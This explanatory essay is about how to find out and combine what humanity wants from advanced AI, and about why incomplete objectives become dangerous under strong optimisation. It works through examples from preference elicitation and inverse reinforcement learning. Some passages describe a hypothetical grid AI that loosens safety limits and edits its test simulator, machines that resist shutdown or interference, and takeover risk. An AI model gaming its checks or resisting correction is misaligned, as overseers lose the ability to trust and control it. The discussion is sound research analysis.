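# Finding out what humanity wants before advanced AI acts on it

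## The question of what humanity wants, and how it arose

What humanity wants from advanced AI is an open question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A very capable system will shape the world towards whatever goal it pursues, so people need a way to settle that goal, but several billion of them disagree about it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety research, put the question to the field in January 2017. According to the text of his talk, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he had planned to congratulate researchers on their recent progress, but he deleted that draft and chose a new topic: "we need a way to figure out what humanity wants."

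The institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers for a conference at Asilomar in California. Tallinn spoke in the session on superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists several people who now run the largest AI companies among the participants, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk.

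Tallinn said that whenever he discussed AI in public, somebody asked whose values he had in mind. He usually replied that most human values are too obvious to notice. Everyone likes the planet at about room temperature, for example, and everyone, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, values their right leg. No survey is needed to know that an AI that boils the oceans has failed by anybody's standard. But his reply helps much less when an AI has to choose between futures that some people would love and others would hate, and Tallinn conceded that combining people's values remained a massive problem.

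Tallinn gave several reasons. Nobody has a complete list of what people value. Asking people won't produce one, because what they say they value differs from what they do value. Any list would also go out of date as values changed. People also coordinate badly on things they already agree about. The League of Nations failed to prevent the Second World War, and the United Nations has a reputation for ineffectiveness despite its part in eradicating smallpox and repairing the ozone layer. This last reason concerns coordination rather than missing knowledge, since most people in 1939 already knew that most of humanity preferred peace. Knowing what people want helps only if it also gives them a reason to act on it together. Tallinn argued that a visible, trusted result could do this by becoming a Schelling point, an outcome people converge on because each expects the others to.

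Tallinn proposed designing explicit mechanisms for collecting the world's opinion about what a good future should look like, a task he called "global preference discovery". The mechanisms would be open to inspection, so that people could trust them to serve everyone, and hard to game or corrupt. To that end, he suggested building in the veil of ignorance, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people judge an arrangement without knowing what position they will hold in it. A participant could then benefit from the system only as a random member of humanity, and would gain nothing by lobbying for a particular country or profession.

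Some of the talk has dated, notably its enthusiasm for blockchain "courts" that recruit random jurors and reward them for verdicts society would find fair. A deeper problem is that the proposed mechanism relies on what people say they want, and Tallinn had just explained why that is unreliable. He did mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their behaviour and might partly solve this. The veil of ignorance raises a separate issue, because it excludes some wants, such as a sincere wish for one's own nation to come out ahead. Excluding them may be right, but that is a moral judgement somebody has to make before people's wants are counted.

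Tallinn also had a political motive. He told an audience full of AI developers that society did not trust them with their power over the future. He thought this distrust was justified, because history is full of catastrophes caused by people who amassed too much power. A public mechanism would let developers show that they were working towards a future other people had endorsed. He also thought the future held enough resources to make quarrels over shares look foolish. At a workshop in Oxford the month before, participants had discussed how humanity might keep a single galaxy out of 100 billion if alignment research failed. He calculated that even one galaxy would provide 50 star systems for every person alive.

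Tallinn acknowledged that tools that help people coordinate also help them collude, and that a badly designed mechanism could trap the world in an arrangement nobody could improve by acting alone. There might also be too little time to build a good one. He hoped for another 50 years before human-level AI arrived, but knew that several experts in the room expected it much sooner. Nearly ten years later, no mechanism on the scale he described exists.

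### An older warning and a newer institute

The worry about what machines aim at is much older than the conference. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that machines could both surprise and outpace their makers. People keep a machine on course by watching it, judging what it does and stepping in, but their criticism comes too late if the machine finishes before they understand what it is doing. With machines like that, he wrote, people need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just something that resembles it.

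All but one of his examples were from everyday life. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for instance, can bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with unsaleable bottles before he realises that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The exception was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. There are too few real wars for it to learn from, so it has to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may follow a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

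Wiener's warning applies when people can't see a mistake and stop the machine in time. If they can, a badly chosen purpose only wastes some bottles. He also mostly assumed that somebody already knew what they wanted and had failed to convey it, like the factory owner who wants to stay in business. In Tallinn's question, the factory has no owner, and a very large number of people have a stake in it.

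The AI Objectives Institute was a later attempt to organise work on that question. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who had helped create the web-encryption service Let's Encrypt, co-founded it as a non-profit. In *About Peter Eckersley*, he lists earlier research on whether powerful optimising systems need to be uncertain about their ethical objectives. He died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over (IAPP, 2023). A fundraising page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, gives the organisation's aim as AI and economic systems with "genuine human objectives at their core". The institute includes economic systems because it treats markets and bureaucracies, like AI, as large systems whose incentives can drift away from what people want.

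The AI Objectives Institute says it works on making AI systems and institutions easier to govern, helping larger groups cooperate and deliberate, and protecting human autonomy. Its best-known project is Talk to the City. People answer a questionnaire in their own words, a language model sorts the answers into distinct viewpoints, and policymakers can question each viewpoint through a chat interface, as in a simulated citizens' assembly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records a recommended grant of $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project, Moral Mirror.

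This is far more modest than a mechanism for the whole of humanity. The institute suggested uses such as union decisions and finding out what people in refugee camps need. It proposed starting with small, bounded experiments because language models were not yet reliable enough for some purposes. That caution seems right, because when a policymaker asks one of the simulated viewpoints a new question, the reply is a language model's guess at what the people it represents would have said, and they may never see it.

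### Some terms

People use the word "goals" for several different things. Suppose six friends want to eat out together. *Optimisation* means searching for the actions that score highest on some measure and taking them, as a navigation app does when it compares routes to the restaurant and picks the fastest. An *objective* is the measure an AI system is built or trained to score highly on; for the app, it is how short the trip is. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. For example, one of the friends, Ana, would rather have noodles than pizza.

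A *value* is something a person thinks is worth caring about. It may explain a preference or give the person a reason to change it. Ana cares about animals and chose the noodles because she thought they were vegetarian. When she hears that the broth contains pork, she will change her order. *Elicitation* is any way of finding out what people want, such as asking each friend or remembering what they ordered last time. *Aggregation* is any rule that turns many people's preferences or values into one result. The simplest kind is a show of hands over which restaurant to visit.

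Ana's noodle order illustrates one of the main disputes, which is whether to follow people's preferences or their values when the two conflict. The waiter could bring the dish she ordered, which respects her preference but gives her something she would refuse if she knew about the pork. He could instead swap the dish without telling her, which serves her value if he guessed it correctly but overrules her choice. Telling her about the pork is clearly best, but someone has to notice the conflict and have time to ask.

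### Pursuing a goal and choosing one

Making an AI pursue a given goal is a different problem from choosing the goal, and solving one would leave the other unsolved. If engineers could make an AI reliably pursue any goal, but nobody had settled which goal, the AI would serve whoever got to give it instructions. And even if humanity had agreed on a goal and written down every detail, an AI whose training failed would do something else.

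Discussions often conflate the problem of conveying a goal to a machine with the problem of choosing the goal. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold describe a "getting started" problem that involves both. People must tell machines what to look for precisely enough that the machines will find it, although people are confused and conflicted about their ideals and communities differ. Better engineering won't remove this conflict, because it is about which goal to choose. Price and Vold give the example of an AI that allocates a health system's resources. Engineers can test whether such a system discriminates in ways its designers ruled out, but they can't determine by testing whether it should save the most lives or the most years of life.

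Price and Vold add a "destination" problem. Machines that held people to a high moral standard might leave them little freedom to fall short of it, which Price and Vold compare to life in a well-curated moral zoo. Choosing a goal therefore includes choosing how much to leave undecided. People could agree that an outcome was good and still object to a machine bringing it about.

### How goals enter AI systems in 2026

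A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it wide knowledge but does not reliably make it useful. Developers then shape its behaviour, in part through learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, usually called a reward model, to score answers. They fit the scores so that a wider gap between two answers' scores means a person is more likely to pick the higher-scoring one. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, so its objective at this stage is a prediction of what the raters would choose. Developers also use AI models to make some of the comparisons, guided by written principles.

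Companies write such principles down in model specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how its specification works. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else, and a "chain of command" ranks instructions when they conflict. For example, a hard rule forbids the model to help a user make a bomb, but a user can generally get the model to mock them, because the policy against abuse is a default. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* describes it as the "final authority" on the company's vision for its Claude models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis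 on character and virtue.

Neither company has fully solved the problem of getting a model to pursue what its document describes. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI put the later GPT-5 models' percentage compliance with the Spec in the mid-to-high 80s. A related difficulty is that no document can cover every value that might come up, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) after studying 300,000 conversations.

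The companies mostly choose the goal themselves. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Spec, and a group of internal stakeholders approves changes, though the company also gathers public comments and has run consultations. OpenAI does not expect more intelligent models to make the choice unnecessary, since intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. The company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that aim on their own initiative, because training them to obey or refuse according to the company's view of the social good would make OpenAI a judge of morality on a very broad scale.

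The latest revision, announced in October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, takes the same line further. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" or what a future society should choose. The model may point out consequences a user has missed, as the waiter in Ana's restaurant does by mentioning the pork, and help them think again. But it should not treat its forecast of their decision as a decision they have already made.

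Following each user's intent is a real alternative to Tallinn's programme, and probably the better one for an assistant running errands for millions of separate people. But OpenAI still chooses which rules no user may override and how the model behaves without instructions. The approach also gives no answer when users' intents conflict, or when a single system's actions affect everyone at once.

### From wants to instructions

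Answering Tallinn's question properly would require finding out what individual people want and then combining the answers of people who disagree. Some of those answers will be hasty or based on mistakes. One remedy is to estimate what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 and called coherent extrapolated volition. Another is to have people deliberate together, so that they hear one another's reasons and can change their minds. Someone must then turn the result into instructions that an AI can follow.

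The order of the steps can vary, and it affects the result. A group that deliberates before it votes may choose differently from one that votes straight away. An AI that extrapolates each person's wishes separately may find less agreement than one that models how people would influence each other. Mistakes in one step also affect the steps after it. If people misreport what they want at the start, even a perfectly fair voting rule will count the wrong preferences.

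## The argument that goals must be settled before powerful optimisation begins

Programmers rarely get a program's goals right the first time. They release it, users complain, and they fix it. People who want humanity to work out its goals in advance think this routine would fail with a powerful enough AI. Their argument goes like this:

1. A strong optimiser pushes the world towards its objective.
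2. It sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out.
3. People may be unable to undo the result.
4. So the objective must cover what people care about before the system acts.

A strong optimiser pushes the world towards its objective more or less by definition. It is less obvious that it would sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. A navigation app's objective leaves out nearly everything people care about, yet the app harms almost none of it. The argument therefore needs a reason why a more capable system would do more harm.

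### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued against giving an AI a short list of moral principles. He represented what people care about as a sum, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, with hundreds of terms for the drives in human psychology. Suppose a designer writes ten commandments that somehow give the AI rough copies of the first ten terms. The copies will be inexact, but the bigger problem is that the AI lacks U11 to U245. If the list covers safety but not liberty, the AI might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

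The number 245 is an illustration, and Yudkowsky granted that human minds don't run on utility functions. He expected actual proposals to do even worse, since a commandment makes sense only to someone who already has the human drives behind it. This objection applies less to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually interpret instructions roughly as intended. But a system can understand liberty well even if its objective gives liberty no weight.

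Ignoring liberty is still different from destroying it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explained how one could lead to the other: the things people care about compete for the same resources. In their model, a human relies on a robot to change the world. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, and the human's utility rises with every one of them. But the human can describe only some of the attributes, so the robot gets a "proxy" utility function that counts J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model also assumes that:

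- resources are limited, and more of any attribute always uses up more of them;
- each attribute has a floor, a value below which it cannot fall;
- the proxy never changes;
- the robot optimises completely, pushing the proxy as high as the resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved from these assumptions that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

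In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two goods, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value of the world is x + y. The two goods share a budget, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a good doubles the amount of the budget that good uses. Neither good can fall below zero. The world starts with 3 units of each, and the AI's objective counts only happiness. The table shows one route the AI could take.

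| What the AI does | Happiness | Beauty | Budget used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spends the unused budget on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Cuts beauty to 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Cuts beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| Cuts beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the AI makes the world better, because it has unused budget to spend. After that it can raise happiness only by reducing beauty, and each unit of beauty removed adds less happiness than the one before. The last unit removed adds less than 0.08 of happiness. An even split of the budget would have produced about 3.32 of each good, worth 6.64 in total.

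The floor determines how bad things get. If beauty could fall to −10, the AI would take it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the true value would drop to about −5.7. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the exact condition for losses without limit. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are at least as good as u and possible with the available resources, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes things worse than u. If the condition holds, then optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or lower, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails, there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns tend to produce the condition, because the more there is of a good, the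 less another unit is worth compared with the resources it uses.

Neth objects that this theorem doesn't show people end up worse off than before when an AI optimises a proxy, because the lowest levels that goods can actually fall to may not be low enough. If the world in his example starts with 2 units of each good, its true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even though the AI has destroyed all the beauty. He also objects that the compactness condition rules out any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an AI could do great harm in such a world.

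Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some good that the objective omits is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that good at its minimum would be worse than today. Complete optimisation must then leave the world worse than it is today. The condition nearly restates the conclusion, but people can check it by asking, for each thing an objective omits, whether any amount of everything else would make up for losing it entirely. For example, many people would give up all the world's fountains for a cure for cancer, but nobody would give up breathable air.

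An objective that covered only the irreplaceable goods would be much shorter than a list of 245, but it might still omit too much. Losing a hundred minor goods together could make the world worse than it is now, even if people could tolerate losing any one of them.

### Omitted, undervalued and unlisted goods

In the model, attributes always conflict because they all use the same budget. In reality, promoting one good often promotes others. A government that cared only about tax revenue would still want healthy citizens, because sick people earn less. The more goods an objective counts, the harder it is to sacrifice the rest without damaging those it counts. But as Neth points out, such links can break under strong optimisation. If the same government could raise its revenue from fully automated factories, it would lose its reason to pay for hospitals. An incomplete objective could therefore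 be fairly safe in one AI and dangerous in a more capable one.

Giving a good too little weight is also much less harmful than leaving it out, at least in the two-good example. If the AI counted beauty at half its true worth, it would choose about 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a total of 6.47, only slightly below the best possible 6.64. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model with a similar feature. Its AI agent values both its firm's real performance and a score from an unauthorised task. Each further gain in the score takes more capacity than the last, so the agent diverts capacity to the task only until the lost business income outweighs the gain in its score.

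The argument often comes with a stronger claim, that getting a superintelligence's values even slightly wrong would be disastrous. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, thinks value fragility lies behind this common assumption. He defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The theorem about omitted attributes gives the assumption limited support, because it covers goods that count for nothing in the objective and doesn't show that every small error in the weights is disastrous.

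In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much a designer would have to specify in a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions. They compare a very capable AI with one that knows nothing. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective might rearrange the whole world. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the value an ignorant policy could achieve.

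Marklund and colleagues proved a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here D is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most achievable outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer needs to identify about a million safe ones to expect one that the AI can reach.

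Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The utility company could rule out both tricks once it knew about them, but it couldn't list every trick beforehand. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

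These figures depend heavily on the assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. Human preferences are far more regular than that. Someone who objects to a blackout in Ohio will also object to one in Kent, so nobody needs to ask about each place separately.

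If the bound is even roughly right for real preferences, however, no survey or assembly could collect enough information to make a fixed objective safe. Settling humanity's goals first would therefore fail, even though the premises of the argument for it would be correct.

### Weak and closely supervised systems

A weak AI doesn't optimise completely. In the two-good example, it might only spend the unused budget, which leaves everyone better off. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law: under a mild condition, a suitable objective containing very little information can still do better than ignorance if the AI's capabilities are limited by the right amount. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues also note that most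 known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the paper containing the original theorem, also records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model to let the proxy change. The human checks the robot at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or switch it off. This doesn't help if the robot destroys huge amounts of an omitted good for tiny gains elsewhere, because the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. If the robot never wastes resources, the human can keep directing it to the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and every round improves the world as long as the robot works slowly enough between checks. If the robot can also leave the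 unmentioned attributes exactly as they were, and each new proxy pairs the attribute that adds the most value per unit of resources with the one that adds the least, the process ends at the best state the available resources allow, without anyone having to write down a complete objective at the start.

Neth objects that this solution requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, but they needed a proxy because they couldn't do that. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping whenever things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. People would only need to know whether the world was improving or declining. Even that can be difficult, because damage may take years to appear and may have other causes. The rule also relies on the AI letting people switch it off.

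Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, doubts that a very capable machine with a fixed objective would let people interfere with it. It might act pre-emptively to stop them, so he wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a related argument about training. Controls on an AI rule out some of its highest-scoring courses of action, so strong optimisation favours systems that resist the controls.

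Both arguments give a reason to expect resistance, but neither establishes how far it would go. Power is useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that an AI will try to seize enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Neth mentions signs that current language models resist shutdown, but it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

The argument is therefore strongest for a system that optimises hard, keeps the same objective and cannot be corrected. If people can reliably correct a system, they can work on an incomplete objective as they go.

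### Why humanity's present course is a poor guide

Even a correctable AI needs someone to decide which way to correct it. Letting the AI continue in the direction the world is already going would avoid a long inquiry into humanity's goals, but nobody chose that direction. People pursue their own aims with limited knowledge and influence, and the combined result can be something none of them wanted.

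For example, most people are cautious about their own lives, but humanity as a whole tries out almost every dangerous technology it invents. Manhattan Project scientists exploded the first nuclear bomb even though some had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Many people tell pollsters they fear AI, but companies keep building more powerful systems, partly because each expects a rival to build them if it stops. An AI that inferred humanity's goals from this behaviour would mistake the results of competition for what people want.

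A few company heads or political leaders may be able to launch a superintelligence without asking anyone else. They are unlikely to be typical of humanity. People who reach such positions tend to be unusually confident that they can control events, and some might like to leave their own values as a legacy. On this view, humanity needs to learn what future it wants before one of them acts on its behalf.

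People are unlikely to have a complete answer by then, because what they want depends partly on technologies and ways of life they haven't experienced yet. This is a reason to avoid irrevocably handing control to AI, however far the inquiry has progressed. Knowing the answer also might not restrain the people in charge. If competition can override a widespread and well-known fear of AI, it can also override a well-documented collective goal.

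### The objection that technical control comes first

The best-known objection to starting with goals comes from the same essay as the 245 components. Yudkowsky compared arguing about an AI's goals to planning the victory party before the revolution, when nobody had yet shown that the revolutionaries could put up a fight. He wrote that without a technical way to make an AI keep to a goal, its designer's intentions would not affect the outcome. He ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" below building one that doesn't wipe out humanity by default. He also thought the choice of goal got too much attention because it was the easiest part to argue about.

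Yudkowsky's objection was about the order of work and how much effort each part deserved, not about whether the choice of goals mattered. Designers can fail on the last step as easily as on the first, and he observed that most revolutions that succeed go on to wreak havoc.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the essay under its earlier name, now considers the question of whose values an AI should serve moot, because nobody can get any particular goal into an AI. It explains this position in *Aligned to whom?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two of its leaders. MIRI expects a rush to superintelligence to kill everyone, and people who disagree about religion or politics can still agree that they don't want that. They could therefore ban the technology without first deciding whose values it should serve.

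MIRI also thinks it is dangerous to ask what to do with a superintelligence. The question makes superintelligence sound like a prize, and governments that believe the winner will choose the future have a reason to race. MIRI would rather tell them that whoever builds a superintelligence won't control it.

Today's models follow OpenAI's specification most of the time, so the claim that nobody can get any goal into an AI is too strong to apply to them. The claim is more plausible for a superintelligence that nobody could correct, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how such a system would act. Even if MIRI is right about superintelligence, there are reasons to begin work on goals now.

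One reason to settle goals first is that finding out what people want takes time, as the years since Tallinn's talk have shown. *Viatopia* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that almost no one has described a good future after superintelligence, even though several of the biggest companies are racing to build it. Forethought expects the change to be too fast and too large for people to get by without a plan.

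People may also need a method at short notice. Technical progress is hard to predict, and a breakthrough in controlling AI could arrive before any public process was ready. The developers who made it would then probably use whatever document they already had. A method already tested on smaller decisions would give them an alternative, even if nobody had yet used it to settle humanity's goals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends working on the values of AI systems as well as on controlling them, and delaying decisions that could commit civilisation to a single path.

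The remaining reply is that a fair procedure could weaken the motive to race. Yudkowsky wanted a starting point that gave people nothing to fight over. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Dennis can advise the programmers, but they delete any adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. So he has to recommend a general policy, and he has little reason to favour one that gives the world to another individual. If every serious project expected to use the same impartial procedure, it would matter less which finished first.

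*If Anyone Builds It* partly concedes this. It describes proposals, including Yudkowsky's own, that try to treat everyone fairly without rewarding whoever finishes first, and it suggests all living humans as the obvious group to include. MIRI still worries that people could argue endlessly over the details and derail a ban.

A fair procedure would reduce the motive to race only if rivals trusted one another to use it. A government that expected its opponent to cheat would still want to finish first, and companies would still want the profits along the way. Outsiders would therefore need a way to check what goal a developer had given its AI. That is partly a technical problem, so work on control and work on goals depend on each other more than the victory-party comparison suggests.

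The objection about order is right about priorities, but it doesn't show that work on goals should wait. An agreed goal is useless in an AI that won't pursue it, and governments shouldn't wait for a theory of human values before they restrict a dangerous technology. But the people who can design surveys and citizens' assemblies mostly can't solve the technical problems, so the two kinds of work compete more for political attention than for talent. MIRI's warning applies mainly to the competition for political attention, and small experiments with ways of consulting people are unlikely to set off a race.

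The original conclusion that the objective must cover what people care about before the system acts holds only for a powerful system that nobody can correct. Since a complete objective may be impossible to write, the same premises support not building such a system at least as strongly as they support settling its goals first. If people could still correct the system, they could leave most of their goals open. They would still need early agreement on which losses nothing could make up for, and on who may change the objective and how.

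## Learning what one person wants

Ben has been telling his friends since January that he wants to quit social media, and he means it. Most nights he still scrolls through short videos in bed until one in the morning. When a friend talks it through with him, Ben concludes that he doesn't want to quit after all. He wants to get rid of the videos but keep the messages, because he uses them to stay in touch with his sister, who lives abroad.

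An AI trying to help Ben could go by any of these. What he tells his friends is a *stated preference*. His scrolling is evidence of a *revealed preference*, which economists infer from what somebody chooses. The conclusion he reached with his friend is a *reflective preference*, one he endorses after thinking about it. The AI would delete the app if it followed his stated preference, line up more videos if it followed his revealed preference, and block only the videos if it followed his reflective preference.

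Each kind of evidence can mislead. Statements are easy to make and often vague. Choosing means giving something up, but Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choices also reflect addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and that a record of choices doesn't separate these from values. Reflection can correct mistakes, but Ben might have reached a different conclusion with a different friend.

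### What people say and what they choose

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI learns more from people's words or from their choices. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a person's choices, and another saw only their instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose from 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two choices were enough for Claude to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

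The gap is small, and most of it seems to arise because people have trouble putting their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices. About a quarter of people were easier to predict from their own instructions than from their choices. But when people picked one of the two copies to act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance.

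The experiment measured success by what people later chose. That is reasonable for lotteries, but an AI that correctly predicted that Ben would scroll again tonight would also get a perfect score.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they valued with how they scored AI answers, a setting closer to how developers train language models. It used PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual or creative, then talked to several models and scored their answers. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. Length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey didn't ask about it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

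People's stated priorities barely predicted which measurable features of a text they would reward, partly because the measures were poor. For example, Chen and colleagues estimated how informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalised words, which had little to do with how informative people found it. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who said they cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others thought were good at it.

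Specific requests were more useful than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. Similarly, an AI could do more with "no videos after eleven" than with Ben's wish to spend his time better. Learning each person's tastes from their scores was hard, even though people differed in stable ways. A typical participant had only six conversations, and information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points. AI answers also differ in many more respects than lotteries, where two choices may reveal a lot about a person's preferences.

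### Working back from behaviour to goals

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an AI a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the AI learns to act in ways that earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with stating the problem in 2000. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that could act successfully. Copying behaviour isn't enough if the AI is supposed to do better than the person, because it would also copy the person's mistakes, such as Ben's staying up to scroll.

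In Ben's case, the method would work like this:

1. Record what he does in each situation. Over ten nights, he scrolls on nine and puts the phone down on one.
2. Propose values for scrolling and for stopping.
3. Assume a rule that connects his values to his actions.
4. Calculate how likely the recorded behaviour would be under each proposal.
5. Keep the values that make it most likely, and use them to decide how to help him.

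Early methods looked for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. Later ones usually allow for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common rule, Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are more likely but never certain:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

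The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always picking the best. With two options, the odds of scrolling are exp(β × d), where d is the value of scrolling minus the value of stopping. Ben's odds are nine to one, so β × d must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Scrolling is then worth about 2.2 units more to him than stopping if β is 1, and about 1.1 units more if β is 2.

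The data determine only the product of β and d. This is harmless as long as β is positive, because a wrong guess about a person's randomness only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. We would still infer that Ben prefers scrolling. A realistic model would also have to add up rewards over time, because tonight's scrolling affects tomorrow.

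More observation can settle some questions. Ben might scroll because he loves the videos or because the phone is next to his pillow. If he leaves the phone in the kitchen one night and gets up to fetch it, having it nearby can't be the only reason he scrolls.

But β could also be −1. Then d is −2.2, so Ben prefers stopping but mostly picks the option he likes less. The predicted odds of scrolling are still nine to one. The usual method excludes this possibility by requiring that β not be negative.

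### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An AI sees only the result, p(R). For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R). If the opposite planner has the opposite rewards, the two minus signs cancel:

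−p(−R) = p(R)

So a rational person with some set of goals and an anti-rational person with the opposite goals would act the same way. The table gives four accounts of Ben at 11 p.m., when he can either keep scrolling or stop.

| Account of Ben | Value of scrolling | Value of stopping | How he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes the videos | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value | Scrolls |
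| Anti-rational, dislikes the videos | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value | Scrolls |
| Has no goals | 0 | 0 | Scrolls whatever the values | Scrolls |
| Dislikes the videos, but is weak-willed at night | −1 | 0 | Takes the higher value by day and gives in to temptation at night | Scrolls |

An AI that believed Ben was rational would find him more videos. If it believed he was anti-rational or weak-willed, it would help him stop. If it believed he had no goals, it would have no reason to do anything for him.

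Watching Ben for longer wouldn't rule out the anti-rational account. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what he would do in every possible situation. If he steps back from a speeding bus, the anti-rational account is that he wanted the bus to hit him and, as usual, did the opposite. An AI that guesses what Ben wants could do very badly, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits his behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

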